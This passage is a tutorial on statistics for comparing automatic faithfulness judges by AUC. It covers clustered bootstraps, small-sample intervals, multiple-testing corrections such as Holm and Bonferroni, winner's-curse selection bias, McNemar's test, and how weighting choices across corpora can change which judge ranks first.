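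| ρ within articles | Design effect | Effective number of summaries | 95% interval for ANLI minus Q2, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,600 | −0.7 to 4.1 |
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 914 | −1.5 to 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 640 | −2.1 to 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 291 | −3.9 to 7.3 |
| 1 | 16 | 100 | −7.9 to 11.3 |

Even a small ρ matters when the clusters are large, but with two texts per cluster the variance can at most double. The interval for ANLI's 6.9-point lead on VitaminC would then still be far from zero.

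Tests of LLM judges often have the same structure, with several answers to each prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for about 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. For estimating the average score, the 20,000 scores are therefore about as informative as 6,000 to 7,000 independent ones, so Landesberg resamples whole prompts when computing intervals.

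### Row, cluster and hierarchical bootstraps

Three versions of the bootstrap differ only in how they draw the texts for each replicate. On SummEval they work like this:

- The row bootstrap draws 1,600 summaries from the whole list.
- The cluster bootstrap draws 100 articles with replacement and takes all 16 summaries of each. An article that comes up twice contributes 32 summaries.
- The hierarchical bootstrap also draws 100 articles, but then draws 16 summaries with replacement from the 16 that belong to each drawn article.

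The rest of the algorithm stays the same. pROC's bootstrap redraws rows, so the other two versions require a few lines of extra code.

We can try the cluster bootstrap on the six texts from the earlier sections. Suppose texts 1 and 6 summarize one article, texts 2 and 4 a second, and texts 3 and 5 a third. There are now only 27 possible draws instead of 729:

| Difference, A minus B | 0 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 1 |
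|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of draws | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Resampling articles instead of rows raises the standard deviation from 0.174 to 0.251 and widens the percentile interval from 0–0.667 to 0–1. Judge B's two extra mistakes each involve a good and a bad summary of the same article. If the second article is drawn twice, both of its summaries are too, so B's mistake on them counts four times.

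### How often the intervals contain the true AUC

In *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023) compared the three versions in simulations. They applied the methods to a test for virus antibodies in pigs, with up to six blood samples per animal. For each setting, they simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 animals, with six samples per animal, and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true AUC. The ranges below cover true AUCs of 0.91 and 0.75.

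| Labels within an animal | Correlation within an animal | Row | Cluster | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.02 | 94–95% | 94–95% | 99% |
| Mixed | 0.45 | 81–82% | 94% | 96–97% |
| Mixed | 0.98 | 63–65% | 94% | 95% |
| All the same | 0.02 | 94% | 94–95% | 99% |
| All the same | 0.45 | 74–75% | 94–95% | 95–96% |
| All the same | 0.98 | 55–57% | 94% | 94–95% |

When the correlation was sizeable, the row bootstrap's nominal 95% intervals covered the true AUC only 55% to 82% of the time. In the worst setting, the cluster intervals were about 2.4 times as wide as the row intervals. This ratio is almost exactly the square root of the design effect, which is 1 + 0.98 × 5 = 5.9.

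The row bootstrap did less badly when each animal had both positive and negative labels, because an animal with unusually high readings then raises some positive and some negative scores, and the effects partly cancel. Most SummEval articles probably have both consistent and inconsistent summaries, so they resemble this case. A system that copies whole sentences from the article is closer to the other case, since nearly all its summaries will be consistent.

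The hierarchical bootstrap's intervals contain the true value too often when clustering is weak, because the method counts some of the noise twice. The average of an animal's six samples already contains their random variation, and resampling those six adds more. With no correlation, the extra draw adds 5/6 of the original variance and widens the interval by a factor of √(1 + 5/6), or 1.35. In the simulation, the hierarchical intervals were about 1.35 times as wide as the cluster intervals when the correlation was 0.02.

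This makes the cluster bootstrap the better default if there are enough clusters. Anglin simulated a classifier that is right about 90% of the time, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and about 30 texts per person. With fewer than 20 people, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was below 90%. When both methods added one invented person with one success and one failure, coverage at 20 people was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. The hierarchical bootstrap's extra width happened to offset the shortage of clusters here, but with only about three texts per person, its intervals were too wide.

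Neither simulation tested a paired difference in AUC. Anglin studied proportions such as accuracy and recall, and Pang and colleagues studied one AUC at a time and left comparisons to future work. The same reasoning applies to a difference, but pairing may make the row bootstrap fail less badly.

### New articles, new systems or both

Resampling SummEval's articles still leaves its 16 systems fixed. This is appropriate for claiming that ANLI beats Q2 on these systems' summaries of other, similar articles. For example, a newspaper that has settled on one summarizer may only need to know how well the judges will do on next week's articles. Someone who wants to use the judge on other summarizers has to treat the systems as a sample too.

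Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) argue in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* that people nearly always use judges on new systems and new inputs. They arrange the scores in a grid, with a row for each system and a column for each input, and resample the rows, the columns or both. When they resample both on SummEval, each replicate contains every combination of 16 drawn systems and 100 drawn articles. If a system is drawn three times and an article twice, the system's summary of that article appears six times.

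In their test, they split the systems and inputs of a corpus into random halves, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the result from the other. They repeated this 1,000 times. The results were correlations between human scores and the scores of QAEval, a judge that, like Q2, uses questions and answers. A system-level correlation compares the systems' average scores. A summary-level correlation compares the summaries of each input separately, then averages over inputs.

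| Corpus | Correlation | Systems redrawn | Inputs redrawn | Both redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC 2008 (58 systems, 48 inputs) | System-level | 76% | 58% | 82% |
| TAC 2008 | Summary-level | 72% | 70% | 92% |
| SummEval (16 systems, 100 inputs) | System-level | 81% | 70% | 98% |
| SummEval | Summary-level | 73% | 73% | 93% |
| Bhandari and colleagues' corpus (25 systems, 100 inputs) | System-level | 80% | 68% | 94% |
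| Bhandari and colleagues' corpus | Summary-level | 72% | 62% | 88% |

A correct 95% interval contains the true correlation 95% of the time, but it should contain the correlation in the held-out half less often, because that correlation has its own sampling error. If the two halves are equally precise, the rate should be about 83%. Deutsch and colleagues instead take 95% as the ideal and conclude that redrawing both inputs and systems is best. Measured against 83%, redrawing inputs alone still gives intervals that are clearly too narrow, and redrawing systems alone gives slightly better ones. Redrawing both gives intervals that are about right in one case and too wide in the other five.

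These percentages don't carry over to AUC. A system-level correlation on SummEval depends on just 16 averages, while the AUC compares all 1,600 summaries with one another, so the choice of systems may matter less. The method of redrawing the grid still applies, and an interval for fixed systems can still be much too narrow for new ones. SummEval also has only 16 systems to draw from, so the shortage of clusters that Anglin describes is a concern. The new systems also have to resemble the old ones. SummEval's systems predate today's LLMs, so redrawing them can't show how two judges would compare on summaries by GPT-6.

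The permutation test from the previous section requires the same decision. To keep the clusters intact, each shuffle should swap the two judges' scores for all 16 summaries of an article together. Deutsch and colleagues recommend swapping each summary separately, because that test was the best at detecting a deliberately weakened version of ROUGE, a judge based on word overlap. But they measured only how often the test detects a real difference. Swapping summaries separately breaks up the clusters, as the row bootstrap does, so some of the extra power may come from p-values that are too small.

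### Corpora with fewer than 100 examples

Even when examples are independent, coverage can be poor if there are too few of them. Hesterberg notes that people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and formulas for large ones, and calls this "backward". With 15 observations, the bootstrap's standard error for a mean is about 3% too small, and the percentile interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side instead of the 2.14 that the t distribution requires. Together, these errors make the interval about 12% too short. Taking the 1.3rd and 98.7th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th would correct both errors.

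Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated AI evaluations with 15 to 100 items and strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the average paired difference between two AI systems on simulated data, with Arawjo's recommended alternative for each type of score.

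| Type of score | Interval | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| Yes or no | Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Percentile bootstrap | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Logit-t | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | Percentile bootstrap | 91.3% | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
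| Ratings, 1 to 5 | Normal-inverse-gamma | 95.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.1% |

The Bonett–Price interval for paired yes-or-no data adds a small correction to the counts. The logit-t interval stretches the 0-to-1 scale near its ends before applying the t distribution. The normal-inverse-gamma interval is Bayesian and uses a weak prior. For the average score of a single system, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data and logit-t for other data.

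The bootstrap does so badly on yes-or-no data because small samples often contain no disagreements. If two systems get different results on 5% of items, a sample of 15 contains no such item 46% of the time. Every replicate then has a difference of zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point. The BCa interval did even worse than the percentile interval on this data, with 55% coverage at 15 items.

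Arawjo's simulated data deliberately include extreme cases, such as pairs of systems where every disagreement favours the same system. On samples from real benchmarks, the percentile bootstrap interval contained the true difference in yes-or-no scores 83.0% of the time with 15 items, 93.5% with 50 and 95.5% with 100. The warning is well supported for 15 or 30 items, but at 80 or 100 the bootstrap seems acceptable on typical data.

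None of these figures is for AUC, but for judges that return only yes or no, the connection is close. Their AUC is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so the difference between two such judges is

½ × (difference in true positive rates) + ½ × (difference in true negative rates)

Each part is an average of paired yes-or-no differences, one over the good texts and one over the bad, so the sample sizes in Arawjo's table correspond to the number of texts with each label. If a corpus has 300 texts and only 30 are bad, the second part averages only 30 differences and contributes most of the uncertainty.

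For judges with finer scores, the main danger is an AUC close to 1. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, simulated 20 positive and 20 negative cases with a true AUC of 0.9. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, covered the true value only 89% of the time. An interval computed on the logit scale, ln(θ / (1 − θ)), and converted back covered it about 95% to 96% of the time. With Hanley and McNeil's standard error of 0.051, the usual interval around an estimate of 0.9 runs from 0.799 to 1.001, which is above the maximum AUC of 1. The logit interval runs from 0.746 to 0.965.

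The logit interval doesn't exist when the estimated AUC is 1. In that case, Zapf, Brunner and Konietschke (2015), in *A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers*, change the data slightly so that the estimated variance isn't zero. For small samples they recommend the wild bootstrap, which keeps every case and multiplies its deviation from the average by a random weight. They tested it for comparing an AUC with a fixed threshold, not with another AUC.

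A difference between two AUCs can range from −1 to 1 and is usually near the middle, so this boundary affects it less. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found that DeLong's variance with a logit transformation gave accurate intervals for two AUCs with as few as 56 cases in total. Chen and colleagues found that DeLong's test had the correct false alarm rate with 50 cases per class. These results suggest that a few dozen texts of each label are enough for ordinary AUCs. Jev's 12 positive examples are too few for a reliable bootstrap interval.

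However, there is no universal minimum sample size. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, simulated intervals for 19 models on each of 24 medical imaging tasks. The sample needed for reliable coverage ranged from a few dozen cases to several thousand, depending on the task, the measure and the method. The basic (reverse percentile) interval was usually the worst of the three bootstrap methods they tried, which is a good reason to avoid it in small corpora.

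### Judges trained by cross-validation

When labelled texts are scarce, researchers sometimes train and test a judge on the same corpus. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the corpus into ten parts, or folds, train the judge on nine, and score the tenth. They repeat this for each fold, so every text gets a score from a model that didn't train on it. But any two of the ten models share eight ninths of their training texts, so their errors are related. Each text also helps to train the nine models that score the other folds.

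Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured the resulting false positive rates. They made two copies of a dataset, scrambled the labels of the same share of examples independently in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. The two versions are equally good on average, so a test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 5% of trials. On Covertype, an ecology dataset, DeLong's test found one in 21% of trials. When they repeated the cross-validation 30 times with new splits, as many guides recommend for stability, the rate rose to 77%. For a paired t-test on the fold averages, the rate rose from 13% to 72%.

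The repetitions raise the false positive rate so much because the test counts each example 30 times, which shrinks the standard error by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. If the repetitions contained no new information, a false positive rate of 21% would rise to roughly 82%, not far from the 77% that Zeng and colleagues observed.

Part of the problem is that DeLong's test treats the models as fixed, and two models trained on different noise usually differ a little. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 210 studies from high-impact journals that compared models using cross-validation, and found that 97% used a test that ignored the dependence between folds. Their test, SHARP, repeatedly splits the data into halves to get pairs of independent results, then uses these pairs to estimate the variance and the correlation.

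This problem arises when a team fine-tunes a judge on a corpus and has no separate test set. It doesn't affect ANLI, Q2 or LLM judges that only receive a prompt. The simplest remedy is to set aside a test set before training. Anglin advises splitting by cluster, which for summaries means keeping all the summaries of an article on the same side of the split. Otherwise the judge can learn quirks of the test articles during training, and its AUC will overstate how well it performs on new articles.

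## Testing many corpora and many judges at once

*TRUE* took its significance test from *SUMMAC*, an earlier benchmark. In that paper, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) tested two versions of the entailment judge SummaC on six corpora of summaries. On each corpus, they used the bootstrap to compare each version with the best earlier judge, mainly by balanced accuracy, at the 5% and 1% levels. Because they ran several tests on each corpus, they applied a Bonferroni correction, explained below. At least one version of SummaC significantly beat the earlier judges on four of the six corpora.

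*TRUE* follows this procedure but tests only the best judge on each corpus against the runner-up. It finds a significant winner on six of its eleven corpora, ANLI on three and Q2 on the other three.

Neither paper describes its test in enough detail to repeat it. Laban and colleagues use the same vague phrase as *TRUE*, "interval comparison", but they too probably computed intervals for the difference. One of their significant leads is only 3.1 points, on a corpus with about 128 consistent summaries. If the judges are about equally accurate on both labels, separate 95% intervals would stop overlapping only at a gap of almost 9 points. Even a paired interval would exclude zero only if the two scores were correlated at about 0.75 or more.

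Laban and colleagues mention that these corpora often contain several summaries of the same article, but they don't say whether they resampled articles or individual summaries. It's also unclear whether they corrected for the two tests on each corpus or for all twelve. *TRUE* mentions no correction.

### How false positives accumulate

If two judges are equally good, a test at the 5% level still finds a difference one time in 20. On eleven independent corpora, the chance of at least one such false positive is

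1 − 0.95¹¹ = 0.43

The family-wise error rate is the chance of getting at least one false positive in a set of tests. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* that this rate is 99.4% for 100 independent tests at the 5% level when no real differences exist. They object to the common habit of testing each dataset at 5% and counting the significant ones.

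Even so, *TRUE*'s six winners are unlikely to all be false positives. If the top two judges were equally good on every corpus, six or more false positives in eleven tests would happen about six times in a million. But one or two of the six could be false, and we can't tell which from the uncorrected tests.

### The Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With eleven tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. Each true null hypothesis then has at most a 0.0045 chance of giving a false positive, so the chance of at least one false positive across all eleven tests is at most 5%.

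Holm's procedure has the same guarantee but can find more differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and only the ones before it count as significant.

Dror and colleagues provide a good example. They compared Mate and Redshift, two programs that analyse the grammar of sentences, on seven genres of English text:

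| Genre | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News magazines | 0.0046 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.03 |
| Newswire | 0.0376 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.23 |
| Web text | 0.0823 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 | 0.41 |
| Telephone conversations | 0.0912 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.41 |
| Pivot text | 0.0969 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 | 0.41 |
| Broadcast conversations | 0.0979 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.41 |
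| Broadcast news | 0.1662 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 | 0.41 |

Mate scored higher on all seven corpora. Two of the differences are significant without a correction, but only the one on news magazines remains significant under either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction. If the newswire p-value had been 0.008, that difference would also have been significant under Holm, but not under Bonferroni.

The last column shows each p-value multiplied by the number of tests not yet passed (7, 6, 5 and so on), so that readers can compare the result with the usual 0.05. An adjusted value can't be smaller than the one above it, which is why the last five are identical. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, reports three identical adjusted p-values of 0.065 for the same reason.

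Holm's looser thresholds still keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose the judges are equal on k of the m corpora. Until the procedure reports a difference on one of those k, it has removed only corpora with real differences, so all k are still in the list and the threshold is at most 0.05/k. A first false positive therefore requires one of the k p-values to fall below 0.05/k, and the chance of that is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

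This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses Holm on four mathematics benchmarks because the same trained models produced all four results. Tests can also be dependent because their corpora overlap, as FEVER and VitaminC do.

We can partly apply Holm's correction to *TRUE*, although it reports significance only as stars, one for p < 0.05 and two for p < 0.01. Five of the six wins have two stars. Q2's win on the dialogue corpus of the same name has one, so its p-value is above 0.01 and at best the sixth smallest. Holm's threshold for the sixth smallest is 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so this win isn't significant after correction. If we estimate the other five p-values with Hanley and McNeil's formula, assuming independent examples and a correlation of 0.5, all are below 0.001 and easily meet Holm's thresholds.

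### Which tests belong to the family

The correction for multiple testing depends on which tests we count. *evalci* ranks nine language models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking. But it corrects for all 36 pairs, because the analysis compared all of them. After this correction, three of the eight gaps are not significant.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applies the Holm correction separately to two smaller families of 27 tests. One family compares a judge called Jev Choice with LLM judges, and the other compares Decider Choice with them. Adding the Decider therefore didn't change any of Jev's results, but the chance of at least one false positive across all 54 tests can be about 10%.

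Either choice can be right if the family of tests matches the claim. Someone who needs a judge for one kind of dialogue, and picks the relevant corpus in advance, has one test to consider. A claim to be "significantly best on six datasets" depends on all eleven tests. If Laban and colleagues corrected only within each corpus, the chance of at least one false positive across six independent corpora could still be 26%.

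Finding how many corpora show a real difference is easier than finding which ones, and sometimes the number is enough. Five of Mate's p-values lie between 0.08 and 0.17, and getting five values that small would be unusual if the parsers were equally good. Dror and colleagues use Fisher's method, which multiplies p-values together, to test whether Mate is better on at least a given number of genres. They conclude with 95% confidence that it is better on at least five of the seven, although they can identify only one of them using Holm's method.

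To check u = 5, we leave out the four smallest p-values and multiply the other three, which gives 0.00158. Three independent tests of equal parsers would produce a product this small 4.5% of the time. For u = 6 the probability is 8.3%, so the estimated count is five. This calculation uses Fisher's method, which requires independent corpora. In a simulation with 100 partly correlated datasets and no real differences, Fisher's method falsely detected at least one difference 23% of the time, while a version based on Bonferroni did so 5% of the time.

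### Choosing a winner and testing it on the same texts

Suppose a developer tries ten prompts for an LLM judge, keeps the one with the highest AUC, and tests it against an older judge on the same corpus. If all eleven judges are equally good and all pairs of AUC estimates have the same correlation, the chosen prompt will appear significantly better about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single prompt chosen in advance. The winner's lead is partly luck, as it was for the best of Su and colleagues' dementia models.

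The winner's measured AUC is also too high on average. With nine equally good judges, a corpus as small as QAGS-CNNDM, and again a correlation of 0.5, the top measured AUC would average about 2.8 points above its true value.

*TRUE* also picks its winner from nine judges, but it is less likely to find a false difference because it tests the winner against the runner-up, whose score was probably raised by luck too. If all nine were equally good, the gap between the top two would be significant only about 0.1% of the time. That rate approaches 5% only when two equal judges are far ahead of the rest, so the 43% calculated above is a worst case for *TRUE*.

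A bootstrap can miss the effect of selection if the winner is fixed before resampling. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) measured how often automatic metrics for machine translation agree with people about which of two systems is better. COMET agreed in 83.4% of 3,344 pairs, and a variant, COMET-src, in 83.2%. They then resampled the pairs 10,000 times and treated a metric as tied with COMET unless COMET beat it in at least 95% of the replicates. This test identifies the metrics close to COMET, but does not measure how much of COMET's 83.4% comes from choosing the best of twelve.

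To include the selection, each replicate has to repeat it:

1. Redraw the texts and recompute the AUC of every candidate judge.
2. Pick the judge with the highest AUC in this replicate.
3. Subtract that judge's AUC on the original corpus from its AUC in the replicate, and store the result.

The average of the stored results estimates how much selection inflates the winner's AUC, and we can subtract it from the published figure. This correction tends to be too small when the judges are nearly tied, because their observed AUCs are more spread out than their true ones, so the replicates contain fewer near-ties. We can also use the replicates to count how often each judge wins.

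A held-out half is simpler and more reliable. The researcher chooses the judge on one half of the corpus and computes the interval on the other, keeping all the summaries of an article in the same half. Luck that helped the winner in the first half then doesn't affect the interval. This works even when the researcher chose the winner informally after looking at some outputs, a process no bootstrap can reproduce. The interval is about 41% wider because the test uses half as many texts.

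### When a difference isn't significant

In *TRUE*, Q2 leads the runner-up on PAWS by 1.5 points, which is significant at the 1% level. ANLI's lead of 5.7 points on QAGS-XSum isn't significant even at the 5% level. QAGS-XSum has only 239 examples, compared with 8,000 in PAWS, so the non-significant result there is little evidence that the judges are equally good.

Kocmi and colleagues measured how often pairs of machine translation systems with no significant difference on an automatic metric differed significantly in human ratings. This happened in 17% of such pairs for COMET and 27% for BLEU, an older metric based on word overlap. Some of these differences in human ratings are probably false positives, but a test at the 5% level would produce too few to account for most of them.

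The power of a test is its chance of finding a difference that really exists. The smallest detectable difference is usually defined as the true difference that the test would find 80% of the time. For a two-sided test at 5%, it is

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference

where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80%. A Bonferroni correction for eleven tests raises the 1.96 to 2.84. Here are the results for ANLI against Q2, again with independent examples and a correlation of 0.5:

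| Corpus | Examples | Smallest detectable difference, one test | With Bonferroni for eleven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNNDM | 235 | 7.7 points | 10.1 points |
| SummEval | 1,600 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| PAWS | 8,000 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| VitaminC | 63,054 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A benchmark with many small corpora therefore loses power both from the small samples and from the correction for multiple comparisons. Collecting more labels can make up for the correction, but *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs of models multiplies the required sample by about 2.1.

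To show that two judges are equally good for practical purposes, we need an equivalence margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter to a user. In the usual test, we call the judges equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided 5% tests, one for each end. We have to choose the margin based on the application and before seeing the results, since a wide enough margin makes any two judges equivalent.

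On FRANK, ANLI has an AUC of 89.4 and SummaC 89.1. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2.2 to 2.8 points, which is enough to show that the judges are equivalent within 3 points but not within 2. On VitaminC, by contrast, a difference of half a point would probably be significant, even though the judges would still be equivalent within 2 points.

### McNemar's test for yes-or-no judges

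*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) compared three LLM judges on mathematical reasoning. An LLM replaced one step in each of 450 correct step-by-step solutions with a plausible step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The judges saw the altered step and those before it, and answered whether it followed. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the altered steps, o4-mini 92.0% and GPT-4.1 82.7%.

For paired yes-or-no results like these, McNemar's test uses only the items on which exactly one judge is right. If the judges are equally accurate, each such item is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Write b and c for the numbers of items that only the first judge and only the second judge got right. The test statistic, with the usual correction for small counts, is

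(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The published failure counts imply that DeepSeek alone caught 27 altered steps and o4-mini alone caught 15. The statistic is 11²/42, or 2.88, which gives p = 0.090, the value that Mittal and Arike report. The other 408 steps, on which the two judges agreed, don't affect it. With three pairs of judges, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/3, or 0.017, so the difference between DeepSeek and o4-mini isn't significant. Both judges did significantly better than GPT-4.1 after the correction.

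However, these tests cover only the altered steps. When Mittal and Arike showed the judges the original, correct steps, DeepSeek rejected 29.6% of them, GPT-4.1 11.4% and o4-mini 10.4%. For a yes-or-no judge, the AUC is the average of its accuracy on altered steps and its accuracy on correct ones, which gives 0.908 for o4-mini, 0.857 for GPT-4.1 and 0.826 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek catches significantly more errors than GPT-4.1 but has the lowest AUC of the three. Correcting for multiple tests can't fix this, because the tests leave out how often a judge rejects correct steps. A bootstrap interval for the difference in AUC would include both kinds of error, as long as the resampling keeps the altered and original versions of each solution together.

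### Intervals in place of significance marks

Bestgen would replace the stars that mark significant differences with confidence intervals for the differences. Any difference, however trivial, becomes significant with enough data, and a star doesn't show whether it is large enough to matter. Stars can also change from one random split of the data to another. Bestgen repeated a ten-fold cross-validation 20 times, on different splits, to see which components of a system for rating emotion in tweets were useful. Three of the six comparisons were significant in only 3 to 7 of the 20 runs, so the conclusion would have depended on the split. The intervals led to the same conclusion every time. The difference in correlation was never more than 0.018, and the lower end of the interval was never above 0.007.

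Bestgen also argues that intervals don't need a Bonferroni correction, because they show the uncertainty of an estimate and aren't meant as tests. This is reasonable for a reader who cares about one particular difference. But most readers of a benchmark table look for the intervals that exclude zero, which is the same as testing every row at the 5% level. With eleven independent corpora, the chance that all eleven 95% intervals contain the true difference is only 57%.

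Arawjo also prefers intervals to p-values, but widens them so that all of them contain their true values at once 95% of the time. A Bonferroni-style widening makes each interval about 45% longer for eleven corpora and 63% longer for the 36 pairs among nine judges.

I think Arawjo's approach is better for any claim that someone picks out of a table after seeing it, and it keeps most of what Bestgen wants. For example, Q2's 3.5-point lead on the dialogue corpus is the one win in *TRUE* that fails Holm's test. The ordinary 95% interval runs from about 1 to 6 points, and the widened one from just below 0 to about 7. Readers can still see from the wider interval that Q2 is probably ahead, perhaps by several points, which they couldn't see if the paper only removed the star.

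## What an average AUC over several corpora measures

*TRUE* ranks its judges by average AUC. ANLI averages 81.5 and Q2 80.7, so ANLI leads by 0.8 points. The average leaves out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC's training data overlapped with both. Including them increases ANLI's lead to 1.7 points. Leaving them out to make the comparison with SummaC fair therefore also cuts the gap between ANLI and Q2 by more than half.

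There are several reasonable ways to turn the same test data into one number per judge:

- The macro-average is the mean of the per-corpus AUCs, with every corpus counting equally. This is the average in *TRUE*.
- The average by task family takes the mean within each family, such as dialogue, and then the mean of those results.
- The size-weighted average multiplies each corpus's AUC by its share of all examples and adds up the products.
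- The pooled AUC merges all the corpora into one list of texts and computes a single AUC on that list.

The first three use the same per-corpus AUCs and differ only in their weights. If d1, d2 and so on are ANLI's leads over Q2 on each corpus, and w1, w2 and so on are weights that add up to 1, the average lead is

w1·d1 + w2·d2 + w3·d3 + …

The pooled AUC can't be written this way, and we come back to it below.

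### Choosing the weights can choose the winner

Here are the results for ANLI and Q2, where a positive number favours ANLI. The intervals treat the corpora as fixed and assume, as before, independent examples and a correlation of 0.5 between the two AUC estimates.

| Corpora | What counts equally | ANLI minus Q2, points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | Each corpus | +0.8 | −0.4 to 2.0 |
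| Nine | Each of three task families | −1.0 | −1.9 to −0.2 |
| Nine | Each example (weights by size) | −3.2 | −3.8 to −2.6 |
| All eleven | Each example (weights by size) | +4.2 | 4.0 to 4.5 |
| All eleven | Each of four task families | +0.7 | 0.1 to 1.3 |

ANLI has the higher AUC in three of these comparisons and Q2 in two. Sampling error can't explain the disagreement, since −3.2 and +4.2 are both many standard errors from zero.

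Five of the nine corpora are summarization corpora, where ANLI leads by 4.8 points on average. Q2 leads by 4.6 points on dialogue and by 3.3 on PAWS, the only paraphrase corpus. ANLI narrowly wins on the macro-average, which gives summarization five ninths of the weight, but Q2 wins on the family average, which gives it one third.

When the nine corpora are weighted by size, DialFact and PAWS account for 70% of the average, and Q2 is better than ANLI on both. But if FEVER and VitaminC are included, VitaminC alone accounts for 60% of all examples, so ANLI's 6.9-point lead on VitaminC largely determines the difference between the two judges' averages.

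The macro-average has the opposite weakness, because small corpora count as much as large ones. QAGS-XSum holds 1% of the examples in the nine corpora, but ANLI's 12.9-point lead over Q2 there adds 1.4 points to the average difference. Without QAGS-XSum, Q2 would lead by 0.7 points.

The macro-average also depends on how researchers happened to divide their data into corpora. *TRUE* counts QAGS as two corpora, one for each of its news sources (CNN/DailyMail and XSum), but counts FRANK, which contains summaries from the same two sources, as one. If we count QAGS once, using the mean of its two results, ANLI's lead shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.2.

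Splitting a corpus in two doubles its weight relative to every other corpus. Suppose DialFact had been released as two corpora, and both judges had the same AUCs on each half as on the whole. Q2 would then have the higher macro-average by 0.1 points, although no text, label or score had changed.

### When an average answers a real question

A weighted average of AUCs is the probability that the judge ranks a random good text above a random bad text from the same corpus, when the corpus is chosen with probability equal to its weight. The macro-average in *TRUE* weights the nine corpora equally, so it is the right number for someone who gets a ninth of their work from each.

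Many users know roughly what mix of work they have and can choose the weights to match. Suppose a news company needs a judge for summaries 80% of the time and for chatbot answers 20% of the time. ANLI leads Q2 by 4.8 points on summaries and trails it by 4.6 on chatbot answers, so if the *TRUE* corpora resemble the company's texts, ANLI's expected lead is 0.8 × 4.8 − 0.2 × 4.6, or 2.9 points. A company with the opposite mix should expect Q2 to lead by 2.7 points. The two judges tie when summaries make up about 49% of the work.

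Weighting corpora by size rarely matches the mix of texts that users need to judge. VitaminC's size reflects how many facts its annotators wrote, and doesn't imply that 60% of the texts a judge will score are fact-checking claims. The size-weighted average has a narrower interval than the macro-average, but it estimates the AUC for a mix that few users have.

The choice matters for current benchmarks too. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents sort scattered records into folders, and weights meeting notes, issue threads and design proposals equally. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second overall, about 2 points ahead of Grok 4.7. Its lead comes from issue threads, where it is 10.4 points ahead. It is 4.4 points behind on meeting notes and practically level on design proposals. By these scores, someone with three times as many meeting notes as issue threads should prefer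 Grok. The 50 issue-thread tasks also reuse only three parent issues, which is a narrow basis for a third of the total score.

### Pooled AUC compares texts from different corpora

To compute a pooled AUC, we merge the corpora and compare every good text with every bad one, including texts from other corpora. A good summary might be compared with a bad line of dialogue. For two corpora, the pooled AUC has four parts, as *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) shows:

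pooled AUC = g1·b1·AUC11 + g2·b2·AUC22 + g1·b2·AUC12 + g2·b1·AUC21

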